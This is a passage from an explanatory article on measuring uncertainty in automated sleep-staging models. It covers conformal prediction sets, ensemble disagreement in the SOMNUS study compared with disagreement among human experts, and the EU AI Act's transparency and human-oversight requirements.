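Suppose the threshold is 0.82. For each new sleep epoch, the software builds a set of every stage to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the model gives N2 a probability of 0.93, the set contains only N2. If it gives N2 a probability of 0.70 and N3 a probability of 0.20, the set contains both. A clinician can use a single stage as the prediction and flag the epoch for review if the set contains more than one.

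The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities either, but it does assume that the new epoch and the earlier examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistical pattern. Sensor data often violate this assumption, for example when electrodes dry out during the night, a replacement band fits more loosely, or a hospital buys a different amplifier. The threshold of 0.18 then comes from conditions that no longer apply, and the true coverage can fall below 90% without warning.

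A change of wearer causes a similar problem, because windows from ten people are weak evidence about an eleventh. Calibrating on many different people helps, but the guarantee still holds only on average. For example, the sets could contain the right stage 95% of the time for nine people in ten and only 45% of the time for the tenth, and the average would still be 90%.

Average coverage can be high even when coverage is poor for rare events such as seizures, and accuracy has the same problem. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class, but they then need enough examples of seizures to calibrate the seizure threshold.

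### Do sleep models disagree where experts do?

Another sign of doubt is disagreement between several models. Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, tested this on sleep staging, where disagreement among experts provides something to compare it with. They trained three types of network on up to 27,494 recordings, with versions that used EEG, eye movements or both. Their combined system, SOMNUS, averages the probabilities from all $M$ models for each epoch:

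$$\hat y_E=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat y_m.$$

The researchers tested whether SOMNUS could identify the epochs on which experts disagreed. They used recordings from 25 healthy people and 55 people with obstructive sleep apnoea. Five experts had scored each recording, and none of the recordings were in the training data.

They measured doubt in two ways. The first is *entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is high when the averaged probabilities $p_k$ are spread over several stages. The second is the distance between the individual models' predictions. If two models both give N1 and N2 a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 for each stage and the distance is zero. If one model gives N1 a probability of 1 and the other gives N2 a probability of 1, the average and its entropy are the same, but the distance is as large as it can be.

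A logistic regression then used these measures to predict whether the experts disagreed. The table gives its AUROC:

| Measures used | Healthy people | People with sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 0.814 | 0.751 |
| Distance between models only | 0.808 | 0.816 |
| Both | 0.823 | 0.828 |

The models disagree on many of the epochs on which human scorers disagree. Entropy rose most near changes of stage, where a 30-second epoch may contain both stages. The distance between models also identified disputed epochs away from these changes, which probably explains why it helped more for the patients with apnoea.

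An AUROC of 0.83 still leaves a lot of mistakes. A system with that score might, for example, flag 70% of the disputed epochs and 20% of the rest. If a night has 960 epochs and the experts dispute 240, the system would flag 168 of those and 144 others. The specialist would have 312 epochs to review instead of 960, but the system would miss 72 disputed ones.

### What agreement between models can hide

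Dei Rossi and colleagues recommend using model disagreement to choose epochs for expert review. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they predicted disagreement between people, not mistakes by SOMNUS. The two probably overlap, but a model can be wrong on an epoch that every expert finds easy.

The models also agree with one another more than the experts do. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the majority, the models averaged 0.944 and the experts 0.894 for the healthy people. For the apnoea patients, the figures were 0.902 and 0.885. Some of this agreement may be justified, but the models learned from the same recordings and can make the same errors. On a large set of hospital recordings, all the systems analysed underestimated deep sleep. For a 50-year-old woman without apnoea or leg movements, the shortfall ranged from about 10 to 30 minutes a night. If every model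 labels the same deep-sleep epoch as N2, the label will look reliable even though it is wrong.

It is also unclear how much a specialist can improve the flagged epochs. Specialists tend to disagree on these epochs, so one person's correction may just replace one defensible label with another. SOMNUS already matched the experts' consensus better than the best individual scorer did, with a macro F1 of 85.2% against 80.8% for the healthy people and 80.2% against 75.9% for the patients. The comparison slightly favours SOMNUS, because Dei Rossi and colleagues compared it with the four most reliable scorers but compared each expert with the other four, regardless of their reliability. Still, a specialist who changes many of SOMNUS's labels could easily lower its agreement with the consensus, like the user who ended at 83.

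Unlike many explanations, this signal of doubt doesn't require a less accurate model. SOMNUS had a higher median score than the individual models in 94.9% of comparisons. But the signal requires several networks and doesn't explain why an epoch is doubtful. The researchers did not test whether specialists make better decisions when they see the flags.

New devices raise the drift problem again. In *The Potential of Ensemble‐Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single‐Channel EEG Signal*, Salfi, Corigliano and colleagues (2026) used three of the SLEEPYLAND networks, together with YASA, on recordings from a headband. The headband normally compares the voltage at one point on the forehead with another nearby, whereas laboratories usually measure against a point behind the ear. The researchers moved the headband's reference electrode behind the ear so that its signal resembled the training data.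 Over 35 nights from 10 healthy people, the combined predictions matched the experts on 88.8% of epochs. This is encouraging, but trained researchers attached the electrodes, and the result doesn't show how the models would perform on an unmodified headband that people put on by themselves.

Dei Rossi and colleagues say in their preprint that clinics cannot yet start using such models routinely. They call for certification and regulatory approval first, including under the European Union's AI Act.

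### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people. For a sleep-staging program, a provider might need to report that accuracy falls in young children and people with severe apnoea.

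Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene or stop the system. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article requires an interpretable model or prescribes a type of explanation. A provider could try to comply using a black-box model, as long as its users can interpret and override the results. The articles also don't set a maximum rate of over-reliance or require an experiment like the one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians could reject the biased predictions but often didn't. A provider that offers an override button and a heat map may therefore not know whether its users can recognise a wrong prediction.

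These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The 2027 date would cover a wristband system that an employer uses to evaluate workers' performance. The 2028 date would normally cover a seizure detector or sleep-staging program if medical-device law requires an independent body to assess it.
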